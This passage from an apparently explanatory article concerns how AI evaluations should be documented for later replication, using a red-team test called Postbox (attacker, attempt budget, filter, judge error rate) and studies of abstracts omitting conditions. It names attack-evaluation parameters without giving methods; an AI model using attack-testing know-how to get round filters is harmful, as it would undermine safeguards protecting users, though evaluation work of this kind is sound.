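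Developers could keep old snapshots and give evaluators access on request, although the cost grows with the number of models they keep available. Saved logs are cheaper, and others can use them to recheck the scoring and statistics, but not to learn how a model would have responded to a new attack. The researchers who lost access to ten models rechecked seven of their own claims and assumptions and found only one still strongly supported. They found every failure without collecting new data.

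Dong and colleagues want papers to include a plan for replicating the results after the model is retired. For Postbox, the plan could be to keep all 4,000 transcripts, the mailboxes and the checker, so that someone could apply a stricter success criterion years later.

Few people will read a table with 15 rows, and papers' summaries already tend to leave out conditions given in the main text. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 2.2% of abstracts on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on, about a tenth of the share for full texts. They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts contained conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. A one-sentence statement of scope would reach people who skip the table if it appeared wherever the result did, including in press releases. It can't include every condition, so it should name the ones that would change the result most.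 For Postbox, these are probably the attacker, the number of attempts and the filter. It is not yet known whether readers would then draw narrower conclusions.

Keeping the full record also takes work, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has not settled which steps evaluators with few resources should prioritize. Most of the Postbox entries took little effort to write down, because the testers had to choose a snapshot, a budget and a success criterion before starting. The judge's error rate took more work, because people had to check 1,040 attempts.
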